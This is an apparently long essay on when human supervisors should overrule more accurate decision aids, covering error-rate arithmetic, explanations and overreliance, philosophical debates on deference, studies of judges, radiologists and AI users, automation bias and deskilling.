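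A supervisor can still be right in a particular disagreement, because h averages over easy and hard cases. Suppose the same supervisor is right 99.5% of the time about the stretch of coast where they grew up. If they disagree there with the 95%-accurate aid, and their errors are independent, the chance that the aid is right falls to about 9%. The supervisor needs to know which cases are like this, and the failure of those 260 combinations suggests that confidence is a weak guide to them.

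### When a doubt is worth acting on

So far this section has treated both kinds of error as equally harmful, which is seldom true in jobs where people supervise machines. Suppose an aid makes 1,000 recommendations and 10 are wrong. If the supervisor flags 60% of the 10 wrong ones and 5% of the 990 right ones, that makes 6 wrong recommendations and about 50 right ones, so only about 11% of the flags are justified.

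A supervisor who overrules every flagged recommendation removes 6 errors and adds 49.5, raising the total from 10 to about 54. An organisation that counted only errors would conclude that it should do without the supervisor.

It could still be making a mistake. Overruling the flagged recommendations saves the cost of accepting 6 wrong ones and incurs the cost of rejecting 49.5 right ones. It pays if accepting a wrong recommendation costs more than 49.5 / 6 = 8.25 times as much as rejecting a right one. In general the threshold is

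(right recommendations / wrong recommendations) × (share of right ones flagged / share of wrong ones flagged)

which here is 99 × 0.05 / 0.60. As the aid improves, the first ratio rises and overruling becomes harder to justify. If only 5 of the 1,000 recommendations were wrong, the same supervisor's flags would need a cost ratio of about 16.6.

Training that only makes supervisors more suspicious may lead them to flag more right recommendations as well as more wrong ones. If the supervisor now catches 80% of the wrong recommendations but also flags 10% of the right ones, the threshold rises to about 12.4, which makes the flags less worth acting on. Cutting false flags from 5% to 1%, with no improvement in catching errors, lowers the threshold to 1.65. When the aid is accurate, supervisors may therefore gain more from learning when to accept its recommendations than from becoming more suspicious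 of them.

In air defence, overruling the aid may mean holding fire. If the aid was right, this lets a real missile through, perhaps onto the crew's own position, which may kill as many people as shooting down a friendly aircraft. A cost ratio of 8.25 is therefore hard to reach. But in 2003, two of the Patriot missile system's 11 engagements were against friendly aircraft, far more than one in a hundred. At that error rate, with the same flagging rates, the threshold falls to about 0.4. Holding fire on a doubt would then be better unless letting a missile through were more than about 2.7 times as bad as killing a friendly crew.

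Two cases are too few to establish a rate, and the crew that shot down the Tornado had so little outside evidence that a 60% chance of catching the error seems too high. The calculation still shows that the relevant error rate is per shot, not per object observed.

Asking for a second look usually does much less harm than rejecting a recommendation. Suppose the 55 or so flagged recommendations get a second check, with errors unrelated to the first supervisor's, that rejects 90% of the wrong ones and 5% of the right ones. The organisation then overrules about 8 recommendations, about 5 of them wrong, and total errors fall from 10 to about 7. A supervisor whose flags are wrong nine times out of ten is therefore well worth having if somebody can check the flags.

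A second look takes time. A building on a target list will still be there in an hour, so the attackers would have lost almost nothing by checking the school in Minab again. When a missile may be a minute away, checking again can amount to holding fire. Even then, the consequences of waiting depend on what the object is. The RAF board of inquiry thought that waiting would probably have led Patriot to reclassify the Tornado.

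### Where independent grounds come from

A second check works best if it brings in evidence that the first judgement lacked. The classic example comes from Paul Meehl, an American psychologist who compared clinicians' predictions with those of statistical formulas in his 1954 book *Clinical versus Statistical Prediction*. He imagined a formula that predicts whether a professor will go to the cinema on a given evening. Someone who learns that the professor has just broken his leg should ignore the formula, however good it is.

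A formula that is right far more often than its user can still be useless in a broken-leg case, because nobody gave it the relevant fact. The analyst's 2019 note about the school site in Minab contained such a fact, if the officials' account is accurate.

Meehl favored the formulas. In a 1989 review in *Science*, he, Robyn Dawes and David Faust warned that clinicians find exceptions too readily. A broken leg is an unusually good exception, since anyone can verify it and everyone knows it keeps people from going out for the evening. An interviewer's feeling that a prisoner has changed may be information the formula lacks, but it is much weaker evidence than a broken leg.

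A supervisor may also be able to check an answer that they could never have produced. *In Search of Verifiability* (Fok and Weld, 2023) gives the example of a maze. Finding the way through can take a long search, but anyone can trace a proposed path and see whether it crosses a wall. Many problems in computer science are likewise hard to solve but quick to check. For such problems, the accuracy that matters to oversight is the supervisor's accuracy at checking. Suppose a supervisor solves 85% of mazes alone and checks proposed paths perfectly, and the aid is right 95% of the time. If their errors are independent, the supervisor would reach 99.25% accuracy by accepting the correct paths and solving the remaining mazes unaided.

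Often the check works for only one answer. A path through a wall proves that this path fails, but another may exist. If the question is which exit is nearest, one valid path does little to answer it, because the supervisor also needs the lengths of the routes to the other exits. Many tasks have no quick check at all. For example, nobody can verify a forecast that a prisoner will reoffend just by inspecting it.

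A separate sensor or system can also give the supervisor independent grounds for overruling the aid. Bainbridge reports a suggestion that a control room should show the main readings on displays wired directly to the plant and use computer-generated displays for the detail. If the computer shows the wrong pressure, the operator can then check a gauge that does not depend on it. The Tornado crew's best hope was a similar independent check, from other units' radar and the second identification code, which nobody had loaded.

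Two sources are independent only to the extent that they make different errors. Querying Patriot about its own classification is an inadequate check for this reason, and asking one AI model about another may be too. AI researchers use some models to criticise the work of others, but Shi and colleagues found a correlation of 0.60 between the errors of Sonnet and Google's Gemini, compared with 0.41 between those of people and models. A person who is no more accurate than a second model may therefore still be a better check on the first.

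Finally, a supervisor may know where the aid fails. Fok and Weld give the example of experienced photographers, who trust a camera's automatic exposure except in snow, which they know it handles badly. They don't need to follow the camera's calculation to know this. Such knowledge can reverse the odds of who is right. In the earlier invented example, the aid was right in only 40% of rare cases, and the supervisor in 80%. If they disagree about a rare case and their errors are independent, the aid has only a 14% chance of being right. But the supervisor has to recognise the rare case without the aid's help.

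Designers can make it easier or harder for a supervisor to see when an aid is failing. Bainbridge points out that automatic control can hide a fault by compensating for it, so that no trend is visible until the situation is beyond control. She wants automatic systems to "fail obviously". Training can supply knowledge of a machine's weaknesses more directly than it can supply any other independent grounds for overruling the machine, since an instructor can teach the known weaknesses in a classroom and then give practice in recognising them. The Army had not done this for Patriot before 2003.

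### Do explanations help people catch errors?

Many designers have hoped for an easier solution, in which supervisors spot flaws by reading the aid's explanations. An explanation may direct supervisors to something they can check for themselves, but it is not independent evidence because it comes from the aid.

The best case for this comes from experiments with mazes. In *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making*, Vasconcelos, Jörke and colleagues (2022) asked 731 people, over five studies, which of four exits a maze led to. A simulated aid suggested an exit and was right 80% of the time. For some participants it also drew the path, which went through a wall when the suggestion was wrong. People who saw the path accepted fewer wrong suggestions in the largest mazes (50 by 50 squares), but seeing it made no clear difference in small and medium ones.

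The researchers think people weigh the effort of checking against what they stand to gain. The drawing saves little work in a small maze, which is already easy to solve, but a lot in a large one. Other results fit this account. A written list of steps ("left, up, right") was tedious to follow and did not help. When the path turned blue after crossing a wall, none of the 15 people who saw it accepted a wrong answer. People also accepted fewer wrong answers when a correct one earned them 50 cents than when it earned one cent. This is encouraging, because supervisors evidently can be careful when checking is easy and worthwhile, but few errors outside a maze are so easy to see.

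Fok and Weld extend the point to 29 tasks from earlier experiments. In most of these, the explanation showed which features of a case had influenced the aid's answer. The explanation let people verify the answer in only five tasks, and in all five the person and aid together did better than either alone. In 21 of the other tasks, the pair did not do better. In the remaining three it did, but it also did so when people saw only the aid's answer and its confidence. The pattern is clear, but Fok and Weld already knew the results when they judged which explanations allow verification. A stricter test would classify the tasks before the results were known.

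Language models have made the question more pressing because they can write a fluent defence of almost any answer. In *Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations*, Palod, Biswas and Kambhampati (2026) gave high school graduates hard problems from an Indian engineering entrance exam, along with a model's answers, half of which were wrong. The researchers chose people who knew some science but would struggle to solve the problems, so the participants were roughly in the position of a supervisor whose aid is stronger. The table shows how often participants accepted the model's answers.

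| What participants saw with the answer | Accepted right answers | Accepted wrong answers |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 60.4% | 54.2% |
| The model's reasoning trace | 75.0% | 54.0% |
| A summary of that trace | 66.0% | 51.0% |
| An argument that the answer was right | 74.0% | 58.0% |
| Arguments for and against the answer | 67.7% | 46.9% |

Palod and colleagues call reasoning traces and one-sided arguments persuasive but not informative. That is a little unfair as a description of the traces, because people who read them accepted many more right answers and no more wrong ones. Their overall accuracy rose from 53.8% to 60.4%, as high as with two-sided arguments. But a supervisor's job is to catch errors, and the traces didn't help with that. Two-sided arguments cut the acceptance of wrong answers by about seven percentage points. Each group had 25 people who each judged four wrong answers,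 so the difference is about seven answers out of 100, which could easily be chance.

Other recent results point the same way. In *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks* (2026), showing people a model's top two answers raised their accuracy by 17.4 percentage points where the model was right, but by a statistically insignificant 5.3 points where it was wrong. In a study by Shi and colleagues, committees working alone were right on 36.7% of the items that Sonnet got wrong, while committees that saw up to three candidate answers with short rationales were right on only 20.6%. The researchers present this as a comparison between groups, not as proof that the help caused the drop. The drop is still alarming because overall accuracy hardly moved, so an organisation that watched only the total would have missed that its supervisors were catching far fewer errors.

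This isn't inevitable. *A Bayesian Framework for Human-AI Collaboration* (2026) proves, within its model, that advice can never hurt a person who gives it the right weight and allows for its overlap with what they already know. The harm must come from people giving it the wrong weight, and some explanations seem to help them avoid that. In *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making* (2026), explanations by a language model didn't help on visual puzzles, but on logic problems from a law school entrance test they produced the best accuracy and the best recovery from errors, ahead of explanations by human experts. This fits Fok and Weld's theory, because a reader can check a logical argument step by step. The theory also fits *Show me the evidence* (2026), a fact-checking study in which explanations built on extracts from the evidence did not make people accept more wrong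 advice. The study also warns that a system could mislead people by choosing its extracts selectively.

An explanation helps a supervisor least when the aid has left out a relevant fact, which is when the supervisor most needs help. *Critical or Compliant?* (2025) tested people on flawed chains of reasoning and found that they had the most trouble noticing omissions. They also tended to trust flawed reasoning when they agreed with its conclusion. A formula that omits the professor's broken leg can come with an accurate and complete explanation of its prediction, and every step will look fine.

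### The case for deferring

Perhaps a supervisor who knows of no decisive fact that the aid has missed should do as it recommends. The philosopher John Hardwig defends a similar view about human experts in his 1985 paper *Epistemic Dependence*. He argues that a layperson can rationally believe a claim because an expert has good reasons for it, even if the layperson neither has nor understands those reasons. He points to a physics paper with 99 authors, none of whom could have done all the work alone. He concludes that it is sometimes irrational to think for oneself, because someone who never deferred would end up with cruder and less reliable beliefs.

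Linda Zagzebski goes further in *Epistemic Authority* (2012). When people recognise that someone else is more likely to get a question right, she argues, they should let that person's belief replace their own reasons instead of weighing it alongside them. She calls this pre-emption, an idea she adapts from Joseph Raz's theory of political authority. The arithmetic of bare disagreement supports it. The supervisor who overruled the 95% aid in half of their disagreements was giving weight to both opinions, and lost five percentage points as a result.

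Fok and Weld draw a similar conclusion about machines. If a person has been right 60% of the time and an aid 99.999%, the person should accept the aid's answer when unsure. Accepting it was the right policy even if the answer turns out to be wrong. They object to grading people on whether they followed the aid when it was right and rejected it when it was wrong, since nobody can know in advance which answers are right.

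Jennifer Lackey objects to pre-emption, the view that an authority's word should replace a person's other reasons for belief. She argues that someone who has set those reasons aside has no basis for rejecting an outrageous claim. She would treat experts as advisers, whose opinions are strong evidence to be weighed with other evidence. Her objection is serious for anyone whose job is to catch errors. If an aid predicted that a professor would go to the cinema, a supervisor who had set aside every other reason would still expect the professor there after reading that he had broken his leg.

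A narrower form of pre-emption, closer to Raz, avoids much of this. Raz held that an authority's directive replaces the reasons the authority was supposed to take into account. By analogy, a supervisor should not reweigh evidence that a more accurate aid has already used, but may act on evidence the aid did not have. The rule is sensible, but only a supervisor who knows what went into the aid can follow it. For example, some staff at U.S. Central Command expected the Maven targeting software to flag stale records, but according to the officials, it did not.

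### Good enough to leave alone?

The philosopher John Zerilli and his co-authors apply similar reasoning to whole systems. They argue that complacency is dangerous when an aid is reliable enough for its supervisor to stop paying attention but still makes errors that matter. When an aid is more reliable still, as an automatic gearbox is, the supervisor's inattention makes almost no practical difference. They therefore advise, with some exceptions, against using a decision aid for high-stakes work unless it makes considerably fewer errors than a proficient human expert.

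The gearbox example is convincing, but Zerilli and his co-authors describe the threshold both as near-perfect reliability and as being better than a human, and a system can be better than a human while still being far from perfect. Among the software they think is arguably approaching the threshold is a program that predicted U.S. Supreme Court rulings correctly 75% of the time, against 60% for a group of legal experts. If the program's errors and the experts' errors were independent, the experts would be right in a third of their disagreements with it, so a complacent user could miss many of its errors.

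Even a near-perfect aid can do a lot of harm if it makes enough decisions. One that errs once in 100,000 decisions will make about 20 errors in two million. A person who errs once in 1,000 would make about 2,000, so the aid should keep the job, with a check to catch some of its errors if that check takes little effort and adds few errors of its own. The aid's owners would also struggle to show that it was this accurate. To be 95% confident that its error rate is below one in 100,000, testers need about 300,000 error-free trials under the conditions in which the aid will work.

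An aid's record of accuracy in tests is much less reassuring when the aid faces an opponent. Test accuracy is an average over the cases the testers collected, but an opponent searches for a case the aid gets wrong and presents it repeatedly. An aid that fails on one input in a million may fail every time against an opponent who has found that input.

Conditions can also change without an enemy, as they did when Patriot's makers reused logic from a system built for nuclear war. Suppose the aid's accuracy drops from 99% to 80% in new conditions, while the supervisor's stays at 85%. If their errors are independent, the supervisor is now right in 59% of their disagreements but hasn't been told. Disagreements also become much more common, rising from about 16% of cases to 29%. A supervisor who writes down an answer before looking at the aid's would probably notice this increase within a couple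 of hundred cases, even after deferring every time, but one who has stopped forming answers would have nothing to compare with the aid's.

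## What people do when they may overrule a more accurate system

If the argument against relying on training is right, supervisors without good grounds for overruling an aid will seldom overrule it. But they might instead overrule it often, and in the wrong cases. Experiments can show which happens by measuring the accuracy of people alone, the aid alone, and people who see the aid's answer before deciding. People who always accepted the aid's answer would score the same as the aid. If people who see its answer score lower than the aid, they must have changed more right answers to wrong ones than wrong answers to right ones.

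### People and AI together in 106 experiments

*When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) pooled 106 experiments from 2020 to 2023 that reported scores for people alone, AI alone, and the two together. In more than 95% of the combined systems, a person made the final decision after seeing the AI's input. The differences are in Hedges' g, which divides the gap between two averages by the spread of the individual scores. On average, people with AI scored 0.64 higher than people alone, but 0.23 lower than whichever of the two did better alone (95% confidence interval 0.07 to 0.39).

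The result depended heavily on whether people or the AI performed better alone. The combination beat both by 0.46 where people were better, but fell short of the AI by 0.54 where the AI was better. Vaccaro and colleagues illustrate this with two tasks that used the same kind of participants, the same screen layout and an equally accurate AI.

| Task | People alone | AI alone | People with AI |
|---|---|---|---|
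| Spotting fake hotel reviews | 55% | 73% | 69% |
| Identifying birds | 81% | 73% | 90% |

On the hotel reviews, people's accuracy rose 14 percentage points with the AI's help, but it would have risen 18 if they had accepted all its answers. On the birds, they corrected at least 17 of every 27 mistakes the AI made. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are good at a task are also good at knowing when to trust themselves. That is plausible, though the meta-analysis can't test it.

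Part of the overall loss may be a statistical artefact. The scores for people alone and the system alone both contain some luck, so choosing the higher one afterwards as the benchmark tends to favour the luckier one and makes the combination look worse than it is. However, the same bias applied where people were stronger than the system, and the combination still scored higher than either alone.

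The same researchers have since repeated the analysis for generative AI, which produces text and images. For *AutoAnalysis*, Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2026) used AI agents to find 420 papers, almost none of which were in the earlier set, and extract the numbers. People with AI again did better than people alone, by 0.53, and again did worse than whichever of the person or the AI was better alone, by 0.35. The researchers checked only 30 papers by hand at each stage, so individual figures may be wrong, but random extraction errors would be unlikely to reproduce the earlier pattern. Only 171 of the 1,955 comparisons included the AI's score on its own, so most experiments on working with AI cannot show whether the person should have stayed out of the decision.

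These results count against the claim that overruling becomes rare. Where the AI was more accurate than the participants, they overruled it often enough, and badly enough, to lose some of its advantage. However, the AI got 27% of hotel reviews wrong, which gave people plenty of reason to overrule it, and most participants had no job or reputation at stake.

### Judges, managers and radiologists

Professionals deciding real cases also often overrule algorithms. In many American courts, a judge deciding whether to release a defendant before trial sees a computer's estimate of the risk that the defendant will miss court or be arrested again. Angelova, Dobbie and Yang (2023), in *Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion*, found that judges in a large mid-Atlantic city frequently departed from the algorithm's recommendation in both directions.

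Those departures are hard to evaluate because nobody can observe what a detained defendant would have done if released. The researchers relied on cases reaching judges more or less at random. Lenient judges release many defendants whom strict judges would have detained, so their cases show roughly how such defendants behave. The researchers used these cases to estimate how much misconduct there would have been if the algorithm had made the choices while releasing the same share of defendants as each judge did. Without a fixed release rate, a judge who simply prefers to release more people would look less accurate.

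On average, the judges' overrides raised misconduct by 2.4 percentage points, or about 15%. Ninety per cent of the judges did worse than the algorithm, while the other 10% did better. Nearly 70% of the judges would have done at least as well by flipping a coin to decide whom to release against its advice.

The small minority of judges who were successful had no more years of experience than the others and overruled the algorithm about as often. They seem to have made better use of information that both groups had and the algorithm lacked. In a survey, they put more weight on defendants' mental health, drug use and financial resources, while the less successful judges put more weight on demographic factors such as race. The less successful judges were also much more likely to have worked in law enforcement, and they became harsher towards low-risk defendants after another defendant on release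 was arrested for a serious violent crime.

Hiring managers show a similar pattern. Mitchell Hoffman, Lisa Kahn and Danielle Li, in *Discretion in Hiring* (2018), studied 15 firms that introduced a test for applicants to low-skilled service jobs. Managers could hire someone with a lower grade over someone with a higher one, and according to Angelova and colleagues, those who did so more often ended up with worse hires. The study judged hires mainly by how long they stayed. Most managers want more than that, so some exceptions may have had merits that the measure missed.

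Nikhil Agarwal and his co-authors (2023) asked professional radiologists to judge chest X-rays with and without an AI's estimate of the probability of disease. The study included 227 radiologists, according to Goldsmith-Pinkham, Tan and Zentefis (2026) in *Human-AI Collaboration in Radiology*. On average, the estimates did not improve their performance. According to *Learning from an Unknown DGP* (2026), Agarwal's team blamed two errors. The radiologists gave the AI's estimates too little weight, and they treated them as independent of their own readings, although both came from the same image. A radiologist can make both errors by adjusting too little when the AI disagrees and becoming too confident when it agrees.

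Supervisors also consider how their decisions could affect them personally. In a natural experiment studied by the economist Alex Albright, bail judges saw an algorithm's recommendations in only some cases. A lenient recommendation increased lenient decisions by 30–40% in borderline cases, apparently because judges would be blamed less if they had followed the algorithm and things went wrong. Fear of blame can also make judges harsher. Angelova, Dobbie and Yang (2024), in *Algorithmic Recommendations When the Stakes Are High*, found that judges facing re-election became much more likely to follow recommendations to detain just before the vote, then returned to their usual behavior. Misconduct hardly changed. The algorithm was presumably no more accurate just before elections, so at least some of this deference had little to do with its accuracy.

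### "Cognitive surrender"

People who overrule right answers also accept many wrong ones. In *Thinking—Fast, Slow, and Artificial*, Shaw and Nave (2026) call the uncritical adoption of an AI's answer "cognitive surrender". They ran three experiments with a total of 1,372 people, including those in a small online replication. Participants answered seven questions, each with a tempting wrong answer. In the best-known question of this kind, a bat and a ball cost $1.10 together, and the bat costs a dollar more than the ball. Many people first think the ball costs ten cents, but it costs five.

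Most participants could consult ChatGPT. Without telling them, the researchers had instructed it to give the right answer on some randomly chosen questions and the tempting wrong one on the others. In the first experiment, people without the assistant got 45.8% of the questions right. Those who could use it got 71.0% right when it was accurate and 31.5% when it was faulty. Access also raised their confidence by almost 12 percentage points, even though about half of its answers were wrong.

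The table shows how often people who consulted the assistant followed it.

| Experiment and condition | Followed a right answer | Followed a wrong answer |
|---|---|---|
| 1: no time limit or bonus | 92.7% | 79.8% |
| 2: no time limit | 80.3% | 74.6% |
| 2: 30 seconds per question | 67.4% | 72.3% |
| 3: no bonus or feedback | 87.6% | 80.0% |
| 3: bonus and feedback | 92.2% | 57.7% |

The time limit made it harder for people to find the right answer after rejecting a wrong one, but it did not make them follow wrong answers more often. Across the experiments, when the assistant was wrong, time pressure cut the share of consultations in which people rejected its answer and found the right one by about 12 percentage points, to 6.2%. This is relevant to a Patriot air defence crew with a minute or less to decide, because the crew must find the right answer as well as doubt the machine's.

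In the third experiment, money and feedback together made participants better at telling right advice from wrong. Some participants earned 20 cents and a lottery entry for each right answer and learned immediately whether they had been right. They rejected wrong advice 42.3% of the time, compared with 20.0% for the others, and followed right advice slightly more often, so they had not just become more suspicious. But they still followed more than half of the wrong advice, and because the same people got both the money and the feedback, it is unclear whether one or both made the difference.

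"Surrender" is a strong word for some of this, because the faulty assistant always gave the wrong answer that many people would have reached on their own. The drop in accuracy from 45.8% to 31.5% is a better measure of the damage. People consulted the faulty assistant on about 53% of the questions. If the whole drop came from those, about 27 in every 100 consultations led someone to miss a right answer they would otherwise have found. That effect is serious, but much smaller than the 80% who followed the wrong answer. Anyone who had used ChatGPT before also had some reason to expect it to get a puzzle about a bat and a ball right.

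The figures can also be reconciled with the meta-analysis. Suppose people supervised an assistant that was right 95% of the time, and rejected right and wrong answers at the same rates as in the first experiment. Out of 1,000 answers, they would reject about 69 of the 950 right ones and about 10 of the 50 wrong ones. Letting through the other 40 errors looks like excessive trust, but nearly seven out of eight rejections would be mistaken. Supervisors can overrule both too little and too much if they cannot tell which answers are wrong.

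### Learning that an adviser is bad

Real supervisors usually work with the same aid for months, which ought to help them learn its faults. Jones, Wong and colleagues (2026) tested this on a small scale in *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* In their first experiment, 123 students discussed five questions on science, logic and probability with a language model. On the first four, the model argued for the right answer always, half the time or never, depending on the condition. Students learned the correct answer after each conversation. On the fifth question, the model always argued against the student's original view.

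On that last question, 95% of the students switched to the model's answer if the model had always been right, and 61% did if it had been wrong four times in a row. The researchers had chosen a question on which each student was very unsure, and they estimated that about 40% would have switched by chance, so chance may account for much of the 61%. Students were no more likely to switch when the model's answer was true than when it was false.

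People were much worse at judging when to rely on a model if they received no feedback. Across four experiments, Jones and colleagues report that people who received feedback relied on a consistently right model 67% of the time and a consistently wrong one 21% of the time. Without feedback, the figures were 38% and 48%, so if anything people relied more on the wrong model. Reliance generally started high and fell only when people saw evidence of mistakes.

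Many supervisors get little such evidence. A bail judge who detains a defendant never finds out whether the defendant would have come back to court. An air defence crew that holds fire may learn very quickly whether it was right, but it may go years without facing that decision. The experiments suggest that people learn little from repetition alone, though they lasted only five questions, and a supervisor might pick up subtler signs of unreliability over thousands of cases.

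### What happens over months and years

The best long-run record comes from a hospital system. Goldsmith-Pinkham and colleagues followed 389 radiologists through 117,063 scans for pulmonary embolism, a blood clot in the lungs, before and after the hospitals brought in an AI that flags suspected clots. In the first year, radiologists rejected 30% of the AI's flags. By the second year they rejected 12%, and the rate then levelled off. Throughout, they disagreed with only 2–3% of its negative results.

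The third premise predicts the fall from 30% to 12%, but the researchers are cautious about its cause. The radiologists may have learned that the flags were usually right, or they may have stopped questioning them. Patient mortality stayed roughly the same, which is reassuring, but it is a crude measure of how accurately doctors read scans. Even after five years of use, some radiologists rejected half of the flags while others accepted nearly all of them.

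Anthropic's *Measuring AI Agent Autonomy in Practice* (2026) found a different pattern among programmers using Claude Code, an AI agent that writes and runs software and normally asks the user's permission before it acts. New users let it act without asking in about 20% of sessions, and highly experienced users did so in more than 40%. But experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in about 9% of their exchanges compared with about 5% for new users, so the higher rate of automatic approval does not by itself show that they had grown careless.

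The most likely explanation is that experienced users moved from in-the-loop control, where they approved each step, to on-the-loop control, where they watched the work as a whole and stepped in when it went wrong. That can be a sensible use of attention. But users may also interrupt because they have changed their minds about what to build, and the frequency of interruptions does not show how many of the agent's mistakes users missed. People who had bad experiences may also have stopped using the product, leaving more satisfied users in the experienced group. Anthropic also sells the agent and is reporting on its own customers.

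### Rejecting a better algorithm

Some people make the opposite mistake and refuse to use an algorithm that would do better than they do. Berkeley Dietvorst, Joseph Simmons and Cade Massey named this problem in *Algorithm Aversion* (2015). In five experiments, people chose whether to rely on a statistical model's forecasts or a person's, and could earn money if their choice was accurate. Those who had watched the model make forecasts, and therefore make mistakes, were less likely to choose it, even when they had also seen it outperform the human forecaster.

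In a review quoted by the blog Conversable Economist, the legal scholar Cass Sunstein says that people forgive mistakes by algorithms less readily than mistakes by other people. He allows that someone who enjoys making decisions may be rational to keep making them. That is a reasonable defence for choosing your own holiday, but a weak one when the decision affects someone else, such as a defendant waiting in jail. Sunstein also notes that the advantage of algorithms is often modest. In the median study comparing them, formulas are right 73% of the time and clinicians 68%.

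In the law review article *Robophobia* (2022), Andrew Keane Woods argues more broadly that scholars worry a great deal about machines' biases against people and too little about people's bias against machines. For instance, we tolerate enormous danger from human drivers and almost none from self-driving cars. If he is right, a rule that keeps a human in charge of a better machine may lead to deaths that attract much less attention than those caused by a machine's error. The bail judges are good evidence for his view, since most of them would have prevented some misconduct, without detaining more people, by following the algorithm. But Patriot's uneven record showed that people have to compare human and machine error rates for the kind of case at hand.

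Algorithm aversion also seems to depend on the setting. Jennifer Logg, Julia Minson and Don Moore reported in *Algorithm Appreciation* (2019) that people often gave advice more weight when they thought it came from an algorithm rather than a person. In the fourth experiment by Jones and colleagues, people went along with AI advisers 83% of the time and human advisers 65%. These people were dealing with a fluent conversational partner, which may be easier to trust than the bare forecasts Dietvorst's participants saw. But a visible mistake reduced trust in both lines of research. Someone who wants supervisors to keep using a good aid may therefore be tempted to hide the errors that supervisors most need to see.

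In a later experiment by Dietvorst and his colleagues, people were much more willing to use an imperfect algorithm if they could adjust its forecasts, even slightly. So an organisation might limit how far its staff can depart from an algorithm and still get them to use it. This works for a forecast of next month's sales, but not for a yes-or-no decision such as whether a crew should shoot down an aircraft.

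### Telling deference from bias

A supervisor who accepts nearly all of an aid's recommendations may have good reason to, because the aid is better and checking it would take more effort than it's worth. But complacency (checking too little) and automation bias (following the aid even when other evidence contradicts it) can produce the same high acceptance rate.

The override rate doesn't show whether a supervisor is doing any good. Suppose two supervisors each see 1,000 recommendations, of which 30 are wrong, and each overrules 30. Both have an override rate of 3%, even if one overruled all the wrong recommendations and the other overruled only correct ones.

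| | Wrong recommendations overruled | Right recommendations overruled | Final errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Supervisor A | 20 | 10 | 20 |
| Supervisor B | 1 | 29 | 58 |
| Someone who always accepts | 0 | 0 | 30 |

Supervisors A and B both accept 97% of recommendations, but A removes a third of the errors and B almost doubles them. Those figures are invented, but in the real example of the bail judges, the best and worst judges overruled the algorithm at similar rates and for defendants who looked similar on paper. A court that tracked only departures from the algorithm could not have told these judges apart.

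Counting final errors would expose B, but it would not show whether someone who accepts everything is wise or complacent, since either would leave 30 errors. To find out, an organisation should properly check a sample of accepted recommendations and compare the effort with the number of errors found. If finding those errors was worth the effort, the supervisor should have been checking more.

Records of what supervisors look at can help too. Goldsmith-Pinkham and colleagues had data on how often each radiologist moved the mouse over the AI's alerts. Radiologists who hovered over about a quarter of alerts agreed with the AI's flags 91% of the time, compared with 81% for both those who rarely hovered and those who often did. The researchers suspect that the first of these 81% groups was bypassing the system while the second was examining it closely. Hovering over an alert is weak evidence of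 thought, and a radiologist can read a scan carefully without hovering.

The clearest test for automation bias is whether people get a case right without the aid and wrong with it. *Source-Dependent Deference in Medical Imaging Agents Under Falsified Findings* (2026) describes earlier research in which incorrect computer prompts led readers to miss cancers they had found unaided. It also cites an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists read mammograms, with a deliberately wrong AI rating in 12 of the 40 cases. Inexperienced radiologists were right 79.7% of the time when the AI was right and 19.8% when it was wrong. Very experienced radiologists did better, at 82.3% and 45.5%, but still got most of the misleading cases wrong.

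That comparison doesn't show how many of those cases the radiologists would have missed anyway. *Selective Prediction Reduces the Negative Effects of Automation Bias Overall* (2025) addresses this question for another group of clinicians, using only cases where the AI was inaccurate. The clinicians were right on 63% of these cases when working alone, 53% with the AI's advice, and 62% with an AI that withheld its advice when unsure. Automation bias therefore lowered their accuracy by about ten percentage points. Withholding uncertain advice removed nearly all of that loss, but it also made clinicians miss more cases of disease.

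Nobody has published how many of the AI's flags on the lung scans were wrong, so it is unclear whether rejecting 12% of them was too much or too little. Earlier research cited by Goldsmith-Pinkham and colleagues found that similar systems detected 88% of clots and correctly cleared 86% of scans without one. If 15% of scans showed a clot, a system that good would raise about 251 flags per 1,000 scans, 119 of them false, and rejecting 12% of its flags would be far too little. If the hospitals' system was much better and only 5% of its flags were false, rejecting 12% would be too much.

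Follow-up scans cannot show whether the fall from 30% to 12% reflects learning or automation bias, because a clot can dissolve under treatment before the patient returns. The hospitals could test this by giving a random sample of flagged scans to other radiologists who cannot see the flags, and having experts settle any disagreements. If the original radiologists accepted false flags that these readers rejected, the fall would look much more like automation bias than learning.

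## How supervisors lose skill when the aid decides

The fourth premise of the argument against relying on training is that the skill needed to overrule an aid fades without practice and feedback. Doctors who have stopped questioning an AI's flags may still be able to read a scan as well as ever, but if the premise is right, that ability will decline over time.

A supervisor can lack that competence for several reasons. Some people have lost a skill, like Bainbridge's veteran plant operators, who overshoot like novices after years of monitoring. Others never acquired it, because the aid was already doing the work when they were hired. Still others have the skill but have lost track of what is going on. The officer in the F-18 shootdown may have known how automatic mode worked but forgotten that his batteries were in it. A refresher course might help the veteran, but not a newcomer who never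 learned the skill, and the officer mainly needed to know the current setting.

The Macroresilience blog essay *Deskilling and The Cul-de-Sac of Near Perfect Automation* extends Bainbridge's worry about the next generation of plant operators to other jobs, such as financial trading. A derivatives trader who spent years with simple models can usually sense when a complex pricing system is malfunctioning, but a trader who has only used the complex system may have nothing to compare it with. Going back to the old tools would not help, since the newer staff never learned to use them. The essay has no data, but if it is right, a trial of a new aid with experienced staff will miss the problem.

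### Fewer decisions and fewer errors to learn from

Supervisors who defer to an aid can lose skill, which can lead them to defer even more. Suppose a hospital's aid improves, and the doctors accept more of its answers and decide fewer cases themselves. They get less practice and fewer chances to learn from comparing their own decisions with laboratory results, so their judgement weakens. They now have more reason to defer, and the following year they decide even fewer cases alone.

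Even diligent supervisors can lose skill when an aid decides. If an 85% accurate supervisor works with a 95% accurate aid, and their errors are independent, the supervisor is right in 23% of their disagreements. If the supervisor's accuracy slips to 75%, that falls to 14%. Given that record, it makes sense for the supervisor to defer a little more.

A better aid also gives its supervisor less experience of failure. Someone who sees 1,000 recommendations a year encounters 50 errors, or about one a week, if the aid is wrong 5% of the time. If it is wrong 0.1% of the time, they encounter one error a year on average, and none in more than a third of years. If there are ten equally common kinds of error, they see each kind about five times a year with the worse aid and about once a decade with the better one.

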